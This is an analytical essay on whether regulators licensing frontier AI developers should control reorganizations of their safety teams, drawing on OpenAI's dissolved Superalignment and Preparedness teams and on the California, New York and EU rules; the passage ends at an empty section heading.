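# Regulatory approval for reorganizing safety teams at licensed AI developers

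## Safety functions, licences and the question of approval

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ people to find out what harm a new model could do, monitor models already in use, and advise managers against releases that look unsafe. Legislators and researchers have proposed requiring these firms to hold a government licence. A regulator deciding whether to grant one would have good reason to assess the people doing this safety work as well as the models.

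Suppose a firm gets such a licence, and a year later its managers want to dissolve the team that tests its models for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill thousands of people or escaping its developer's control. The managers may have a sound reason, since testers might do better work beside the engineers who train the models. Or they may resent the team for delaying two launches. They would probably write much the same internal memo in either case. Must the firm get the regulator's approval first?

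Nuclear regulators have long had to answer a similar question about reactor operators. For AI, the question is still hypothetical because the licence is only a proposal.

### What a frontier AI licence would be

Software firms can normally release products without permission and are held responsible afterwards for any damage, whereas a licensing system requires them to get a public authority's approval before they act. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this "approval regulation" and illustrates it with the US Federal Aviation Administration, Food and Drug Administration and Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A nuclear company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it.

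AI licensing could have two stages as well. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguished a licence to deploy a new model widely from a licence to develop one. The deployment licence looks more like the permits used in other dangerous industries. But thieves can steal a model, or an insider can leak it, before its release, so a development licence might be a useful complement. They reserved both licences for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation looks inadequate, and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

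Licensing had respectable backing at the time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approval regulation, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing regime". The same paper describes a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the most relevant proposal here, which would have made licences conditional on developers "maintaining" programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. To meet that condition, a firm would have to keep the programmes running and staffed.

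Interest in licensing then declined in Washington. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that grew more worried about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Researchers and advocates continued to propose licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed that only developers who submit to oversight should have authority to train potentially risky frontier systems, using access to the newest AI chips as leverage. The advocacy group ControlAI wants three tiers of licence. Developers would need the first, a training licence, for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

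The idea returned to Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause work on other advanced ones until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After the pause, firms could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department, which would in effect license the company (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. Its prospects improved somewhat after the November elections. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described it as gaining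 momentum with the incoming Democratic majority, though it was unclear whether the party's moderates would support it.

Other American proposals place the power of approval elsewhere. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The FRONTIER Act would license the independent organizations that verify developers' work and call for publication and incident reports from the developers themselves, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

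The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that three steps the US government took in June 2026 together amount to a licensing regime for frontier models with no statute behind it. First, President Trump's executive order of June 2 created a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). One clause says the section creating the framework does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to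 a small group of partners at the government's request. A White House official denied giving approvals for releases, according to a CNBC report reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The Center, a progressive advocacy group, has the stronger argument where models are concerned. A firm that has seen a competitor lose its product for failing to satisfy officials will treat their requests as conditions. But the power the Center describes covers the standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when it is released to the public, not how the developer organizes its safety work. A firm could therefore dissolve the team that tested a model the day after winning clearance for it.

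### Safety functions and safety teams

A safety function is a job that keeps risk down, whichever team does it. The main ones follow from how developers already say they manage risk. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that defines capability thresholds and requires stronger security and deployment controls for models that cross them.

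Such a scheme depends on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Evaluators try to get a model to do harmful things, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and measure how far it gets. If they test badly or too late, a model can cross a threshold without anyone noticing, and the stronger controls never take effect.

Security teams protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. Monitoring covers both the models that customers use and those that run inside the company, where a model may write code or operate other systems months before the public sees it. Alignment researchers study how to make models do what their developers intend and how to tell when they only appear to. Their results may take years to matter, so a firm can cut this work without visibly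 affecting the next release.

The last function is advising on a release or blocking it. The staff responsible gather the findings, make a recommendation to the people who decide and, in some firms, can veto the release. This work takes few staff but a good deal of authority. Without that authority, managers can ignore what the other functions report.

A safety team is a named unit that carries out one or more of these functions, but either can exist without the other. If a firm has twenty people who test models for biological-weapons risk, it could close their team and still preserve the function by moving all twenty into a larger evaluation group, together with their computing budget and their say over releases. If the firm instead kept the team and its name on the website, but let it shrink to four people and stopped waiting for their results before a launch, the team would remain but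 the function would be lost.

A rule about teams would stop the harmless change and miss the harmful one. It would also struggle with the most common defence of a closure, which is that the work continues elsewhere in the company, as OpenAI said in 2024 when it dissolved its Superalignment team. That may be perfectly true. To check it, a regulator needs to know what the work was: which functions existed, who performed them, with what skills, computing power and authority. A written record of this kind is a baseline, and without one there is nothing to measure a reorganization against. ("Reorganization" here means any decision that disbands, merges, shrinks or moves a safety team, or changes whom it reports to.)

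### Why a regulator might want a say

When a regulator licenses a developer based partly on how the developer is organized, a change to that organization removes part of the reason for granting the licence.

How much the developer's own evaluators matter to the decision depends on what the regulator looked at. They would matter much less if government testers examined every model before release and after each update. That would take a great many testers, who would still need some way to see the models a firm uses only internally. Judging models alone may also miss some of the risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so their capabilities and risks come partly from this "scaffolding" and from the computing power used to run them. Rules that pick out models by a technical measure, such as the computing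 power used in training, may also go out of date quickly.

Both points favour judging the firm on whether it has competent people, whether they have the means to test what it is currently building, and whether anyone listens to them. The more a licence depends on these things, the stronger the reliance argument. The argument is fairly weak for a licence that covers one model after independent tests of that model.

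### The range of controls

Even a regulator with a strong interest in the safety organization does not have to demand a veto over changes to it. The table shows how six possible controls, from weakest to strongest, would apply to the firm that wants to dissolve its testing team.

| Control | What the firm must do | When the regulator learns | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Perhaps never, or from the press | The change stands |
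| Publication afterwards | Post a public account of the change | When the public does | The change stands |
| Notice afterwards | Report to the regulator by a deadline | After the event, perhaps with confidential detail | The change stands |
| Notice beforehand | Report the plan, then proceed on the planned date | Before the event | The change goes ahead |
| Notice with call-in | Report the plan and wait a set period | Before the event | The change goes ahead when the period ends |
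| Prior approval | Apply and wait for a decision | Before the event | The change does not go ahead |

Publication relies on journalists, customers and the firm's own staff to object, but they see only what the firm chose to write. Notice to a regulator can include names, budgets and unflattering reasons, and the regulator can ask questions about them. Neither can keep the team together once the change has happened. Specialists in this field can find other work quickly, so an order to rebuild the team two months later would do little to make up for losing it.

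Advance notice gives the regulator a chance to object while the testing team is still in place, but the firm can go ahead despite the objection. With a call-in power, the regulator can declare during the waiting period that a particular change needs its agreement, and the firm must then hold off until it has an answer.

On paper, call-in is close to prior approval, where the regulator must agree to every change within the rule before it takes effect. The two differ in who suffers when the regulator is slow, short of staff or distracted. Under call-in, a dangerous change can take effect because nobody read the notice in time, while prior approval can delay a harmless or useful change and leave the firm's best evaluators wondering who they will be working for. An AI regulator would be new and would probably be competing for staff with the firms it oversees, so it could easily make both mistakes.

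A regulator can also require notice of small changes and approval for large ones. The effect then depends mostly on where the regulator draws the line between the two. The US nuclear rule requires approval for changes that reduce a commitment the regulator had accepted, and lets operators make many others without asking.

### Controlling change and requiring adequate resources

A decision to reorganize triggers all of these controls except the first. A standing duty to keep adequate resources instead requires the licensee to have, at all times while it holds the licence, enough people, skills, computing power and authority to perform its safety functions, however the licensee is organized.

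Unlike change control, a standing duty covers depletion, meaning the loss of a function's staff, computing power, access or authority without any formal change. If twelve of the twenty biological-risk testers resign over a year and the firm is slow to replace them, there has been no reorganization to notify or approve. Conversely, suppose a firm keeps all twenty testers and their budget but makes them report to the executive whose bonus depends on launch dates. The firm would still meet a duty based on headcount and computing hours, but a rule on reorganizations would at least require it to explain the change.

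An adequacy requirement and change control each have a weakness that the other partly covers. Adequacy is hard to enforce because the regulator has to show that eight testers are too few, probably against a firm that knows far more about its own testing, and the shortfall may have lasted months before anyone challenges it. Under change control, the regulator has the easier task of judging whether the new arrangement is worse than the old one. But a firm whose safety organization was thin when it got the licence could pass that test for years without strengthening it.

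California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, the advocacy group ARI notes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The nearest thing to a federal staffing requirement is a White House accord on independent audits and "robust internal controls", which six companies signed in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as keeping the country on a self-regulatory course. On December 3 the companies accepted deadlines. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX must each form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and hire an outside auditor, by the end of the month. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted,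 and carries no penalties. A company could form its team in December and dissolve it in February, and the accord would give the government no legal means of stopping it.

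## Safety team reorganizations at AI developers

Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, which dissolved three safety-related teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In the summer of 2026 it divided up the work of a fourth, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Microsoft, Meta and Google have closed or moved comparable teams, but outsiders know much less about what happened to those teams' work.

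### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling a future AI system smarter than all humans combined. The company said it did not know how to do this. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. The company publicly promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means access to the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

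In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. They said senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

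Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it promised. According to one source, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each (a quarter as much compute), or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could dissolve the team after ten months, as it did, without yet having missed a target. The refusals still count against the company, since managers who considered the work vital would presumably have found some compute for it. But a regulator with only that one-sentence promise to enforce would have struggled to prove a breach.

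The team's standing seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the company rehired after its staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team then had more trouble getting compute, which they attributed to losing the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage began in the team's first days. On either account, the team was short of compute for months before the company reorganized it.

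Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in the same week of May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted Leike's parting statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also wrote that he had reached a "breaking point" after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved their team and would fold it into the company's broader research. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them.

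Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They also described a different approach that put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical ways of making far more powerful ones safe. There are respectable arguments for that choice, but it changed the work as well as moving it, so an assurance that the work continued elsewhere would have been only partly true.

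Three months later, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate of the wider losses from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April. He estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 were left. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

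That figure is a former employee's estimate, made from outside the company, and it covers people on several teams. In its statement to Goldman, OpenAI praised its safety record but gave no figure. Kokotajlo also said that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, and other employees worked on the safety of existing models. If the estimate is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of its specialists in this area to resignations within months. Most of that loss was depletion that did not result from a reorganization.

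### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it, and the world, were prepared for AGI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI and said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. He wrote in his farewell announcement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". According to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, OpenAI disbanded the team and other departments absorbed it.

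This team's job was to tell the company's leaders things they might not want to hear, and losing it did not remove anyone who tested models or guarded their weights. Such a team has no obvious output for a regulator to measure, and other departments can absorb its staff without anyone taking over its role as an internal critic.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It disbanded the team about 16 months later, in early 2026, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. The team's seven employees went to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who had led it, became "chief futurist".

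Whether OpenAI's mission alignment team was a safety team is debatable. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes the company's description of the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". A Gizmodo timeline of departures tentatively treats the team as the successor to Superalignment. But its seven members promoted a mission, a very different job from that of Superalignment's 25 researchers, who were trying to control superintelligent systems. The word "alignment" in both names may account for much of the confusion. Ropek confirmed the reassignments with OpenAI. Achiam left the company in July 2026, five months after taking the new title.

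### Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team most closely resembled the testing team in the hypothetical licence case. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its most capable models and find ways to contain those risks. The company published a Preparedness Framework to guide the team's work. The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

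The team lost two heads in less than a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that, by a certain point, Mądry was the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, while Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. In April 2025 Candela said on LinkedIn that he had left the role three weeks earlier to become an intern on a team building healthcare applications.

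When Obsolete asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson described a larger reorganization. The company had placed all safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff that decided, among other things, what protections a model needed. Several teams, including those responsible for capabilities, evaluations and mitigations, now shared the preparedness work. The committee had operated this way for two months before the public learned of the arrangement.

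OpenAI published a new version of the framework the same day. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed the update but noticed that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given further training in risky fields such as bioengineering. The Financial Times had reported the week before that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson disputed that description and called the company's safety practices rigorous. Both complaints concern the amount of testing, which can fall regardless of how many testers the company employs or which team they are on.

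In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. That summer the company reorganized its safety work twice, first by merging safety and research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported the merger in July, along with the departure of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger to staff in a memo seen by WIRED. He attributed it to rising demands on safety, because the company was training models at a much faster pace and releasing them after shorter cycles. Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams reported to her. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

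In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks before the team was disbanded, OpenAI had disclosed a serious security incident involving models under test. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the newspaper's report that responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk had passed to senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro stayed at the company in a narrower role, studying AI systems that improve themselves.

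OpenAI denied the Financial Times story, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety.

Both accounts say the work is assigned by risk area, with a senior person responsible for each. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which may be partly a matter of definition. OpenAI's reply says Jain oversaw all the risk areas, which answers the concern in The Next Web's original article that nobody had an overall view any longer. Under the July arrangement, Jain reported to an executive responsible for both research and safety.

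Neither account shows whether the reorganization weakened the safety function, which is what a regulator would most want to know. OpenAI's statement gave no headcount or compute budget for any of the risk areas, before or after the change. It also did not explain who could delay a release, or whether that person had gained or lost authority since June.

OpenAI also gave two different, though compatible, reasons for the change. Brockman presented it as strengthening safety. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, reported that he said it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", and that advancing technology required more robust safeguards. The Next Web reported that the company also called it streamlining, at a time when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public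 and Altman was telling staff to cut back on "side quests". Some staff were unconvinced, and one described to the Financial Times "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

The most useful evidence on the effect of the change is favourable to OpenAI, but there is very little of it. In early August, days after the reported disbandment, the company slowed work on its next model because it found that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. The company was therefore still measuring this capability, and someone with authority acted on the result. But the evaluation may have begun under the old arrangement, and OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the work. A single slowdown within days of a reorganization also cannot show how the new arrangement will work a year later.

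None of the reporting on the earlier OpenAI episodes traces a particular harm to the closure of a team either. Outsiders would find it hard to establish such a link. If a smaller or less independent group misses a dangerous capability, the public may never learn that the model had it. If an accident follows, investigators would still have to work out whether the old team would have caught the problem.

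### Microsoft, Meta and Google

Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. A reorganization in October 2022 left it with about seven members, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 job cuts. After former employees described the cuts to the press, Microsoft said it was increasing its overall investment in responsible AI. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets internal rules.

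The closure made the news, but the earlier reorganization had affected about three times as many people. By March 2023, managers were deciding what to do with the few who remained. A regulator notified only of closures would have become involved after most people had left the team.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information, a technology news site. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a public post that this would bring the teams closer to where the company builds its models.

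These teams mostly dealt with unfair or harmful behaviour in products, so a licence focused on catastrophic risk might not have covered them. They are relevant because their managers, like OpenAI's later, had to choose between a separate group and specialists working alongside engineers, and defended their decisions in much the same terms.

### Resignations and dismissals

Safety staff also leave when there is no reorganization. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quit within 24 hours of each other the same week. These departures do not show that either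 company had weakened its safety work, because firms replace people who leave and a research team can continue without its former head.

OpenAI's losses have been heavier. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that the heads of safety systems and ethics and the chief futurist were among those who left in the summer of 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left that summer. But the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer were leaving too, and one source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. Because so many executives left at once, the safety leaders' exits are weaker evidence that OpenAI was cutting back on safety in particular.

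David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit the company in October. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thought the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule. If he is right, a rule about reorganizations would not fix the main problem. But he also thought that frontier developers needed the rigour of a nuclear plant, where regulators do control organizational changes.

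Days later OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, and the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

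Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in, although talking to METR was his job.

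Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A licensed firm would need to be able to dismiss an employee who leaks secrets, whatever their team. But three dismissals can end a small project, just as a reorganization can. The researchers also feared that these dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

### How the changes became public

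For almost every change, the first public word came from a journalist or a member of the staff concerned.

| Change | Staff affected, where known | First public word |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft closes ethics and society, 2023 | About 7, after an earlier cut from about 30 | Press, from former employees |
| Meta splits up Responsible AI, 2023 | Not public | The Information |
| Google moves Responsible AI, 2024 | Not public | The company |
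| OpenAI dissolves Superalignment, 2024 | About 25 | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI replaces head of Preparedness, 2024 | 1 | The Information |
| OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness, 2024 | Not public | The team's departing leader |
| Head of Preparedness steps down, 2025 | 1 | His LinkedIn page |
| OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment, 2026 | 7 | Platformer |
| OpenAI merges safety and research, 2026 | Not public | WIRED, from an internal memo |
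| OpenAI divides up Preparedness work, 2026 | Not public | Financial Times |

The list is probably incomplete, since it contains only changes that somebody chose to reveal. It may also make OpenAI seem to reorganize more often than its competitors because more reporters have sources there. If few changes have been reported at another developer, its safety teams could be stable, or it could have reorganized them without the changes becoming public.

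Another weakness of relying on employees is that they can have a great deal to lose. Kahn's sources in 2024 stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the shares they had earned. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, the company could take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the provision, that he had not known about it and was embarrassed by it, and that he would have it changed. A clause like that can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it.

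Employees may not know the answer either. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalized that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Reporters also make mistakes under deadline. The Next Web published its article on Preparedness without asking OpenAI for comment, and later acknowledged that it should have. OpenAI told the publication who was in charge of the work only after the article appeared.

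## What AI law now requires when a safety team changes

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish some of their safety commitments and keep them. New York will do the same from January 2027, and developers that sign the European Union's code of practice send a fuller version of these commitments to a regulator. These rules mostly apply to documents, so a reorganization triggers a duty only if it changes something the developer wrote down.

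### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's law, SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, and the ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

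A developer could meet that requirement with a chart of teams, headcounts and reporting lines, or with a paragraph about a committee that meets every month. The law sets no minimum for staff or computing power. A developer that makes a "material modification" to the framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define "material".

Suppose two firms each dissolve their testing team on March 1. In its framework, the first firm promises that at least fifteen evaluators, reporting outside the product division, will test every model before release. It would break the law by dissolving the team while that promise stood. But it could delete the promise that morning and post the new text by March 31, with reasons that nobody has to find convincing. The second firm's framework mentions only testing by "qualified personnel", so the firm doesn't have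 to change the text or explain itself as long as qualified people still run the tests.

The firm that wrote the more informative framework therefore takes on more legal risk, so developers' lawyers have a good reason to prefer the phrase "qualified personnel". The risk is still modest. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

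SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that closes a safety team and announces that the work continues elsewhere might violate this rule if managers knew that nobody had taken the work over. To enforce it, the attorney general would still have to find out what the team used to do.

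Other filings could reveal a decline in testing some months later. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. An official who compared these summaries over a year might notice them becoming less detailed.

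Employees may notice sooner, and the law protects those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes most members of a safety team. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the problem. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Closing a team in breach of the framework would meet the first test. If the closure complied with the framework, employees would have to meet the second, which is hard when the team's job was to find out whether a danger existed.

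These employee protections include the only power in SB 53 that could stop a personnel decision from taking effect. An employee who alleges retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. An order might save the job of a researcher whose position was eliminated after they reported to the attorney general, but it would not save a team that the company closed to cut costs. The protections also don't cover reports to outside evaluators. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company had objected to his communications with an outside evaluator.

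New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments aligning the two laws on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects and gives developers the same 30 days to publish and justify a material modification. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no equivalent of California's protections for safety staff.

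California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The difference might matter, because a bare reference to qualified personnel would be harder to defend in New York. How much harder depends on the state's new regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services.

### New York's registration rule

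New York also has a requirement somewhat like a licence. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The office has already opened registration, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

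The statement lists the developer's names, addresses and main owners, along with three people whom officials can contact. It does not describe the developer's safety work. The developer must renew it every two years, or earlier if the reported information changes materially. A firm might therefore have to file again after replacing a contact person, but it would not have to after dismissing all its biological-risk testers.

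The office could probably change this by regulation. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and it lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask each developer to list its safety functions, who is responsible for them and what resources they have. The developer would then have to file again if the list changed materially. This would give New York a baseline and a duty to report reorganizations without a new statute. DWT points out that California did not give its agency a comparable general power to make rules.

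A New York rule demanding approval would have a much weaker legal basis. The act's examples of further requirements all concern information, such as sending frameworks to the office or reporting after an incident. The act gives the office no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement. Even the stronger version of registration would therefore only require developers to notify the office, probably after the change, because the duty to renew arises once the information has changed.

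Illinois's law, SB 315, differs from the others in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An auditor who asked to see a developer's testing team might well discover that it no longer existed, but this would not happen until the next audit.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU goes furthest in regulating how a developer organizes its safety work. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from those models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to show compliance.

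Developers that sign the code agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, from the board to the operational teams. They must assign people to oversee the whole process, to manage the risks from particular work such as training a model, and to support and monitor that risk management. Others must independently check that the arrangements are adequate.

The code describes an allocation of responsibilities that will normally count as sufficient, in which the senior executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run research or product development. In July 2026, OpenAI put one vice president over both research and safety, which would fit this allocation poorly unless a different executive did the monitoring. The code allows other structures, so the mismatch would not prove a breach, but it would give an official a specific question to ask,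 which neither state law provides.

Signatories also agree that management will oversee the resources given to the people with these responsibilities, including staff, money, information and computing power. These resources must be appropriate to the risks, and the duty is ongoing, so it also applies if they run down over time. If the code had existed in 2023, OpenAI's repeated refusals to give its Superalignment team more computing power would have raised an issue under it, regardless of what the company meant by its promise of 20%. Like other requirements that something be adequate, the duty would be hard to enforce.

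Each signatory's framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility. Within five business days of confirming an update, the company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, access to an unredacted copy. It must also record what it changed and why. California and New York allow 30 days and let developers redact trade secrets. A signatory must reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Losing most of a testing team could easily provide such grounds.

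If a company moved twenty testers between departments, its framework's description of responsibilities might still be accurate, and the company would then have nothing to send. The code is also optional. Developers can prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the code.

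The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect. It can request information, gain access to a model, have a model recalled, and impose fines. If its own evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It might conceivably ask a company to rebuild its testing capacity, but only after the testers had gone. Neither the code nor the Act lets it delay a reorganization while it reviews the change.

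### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

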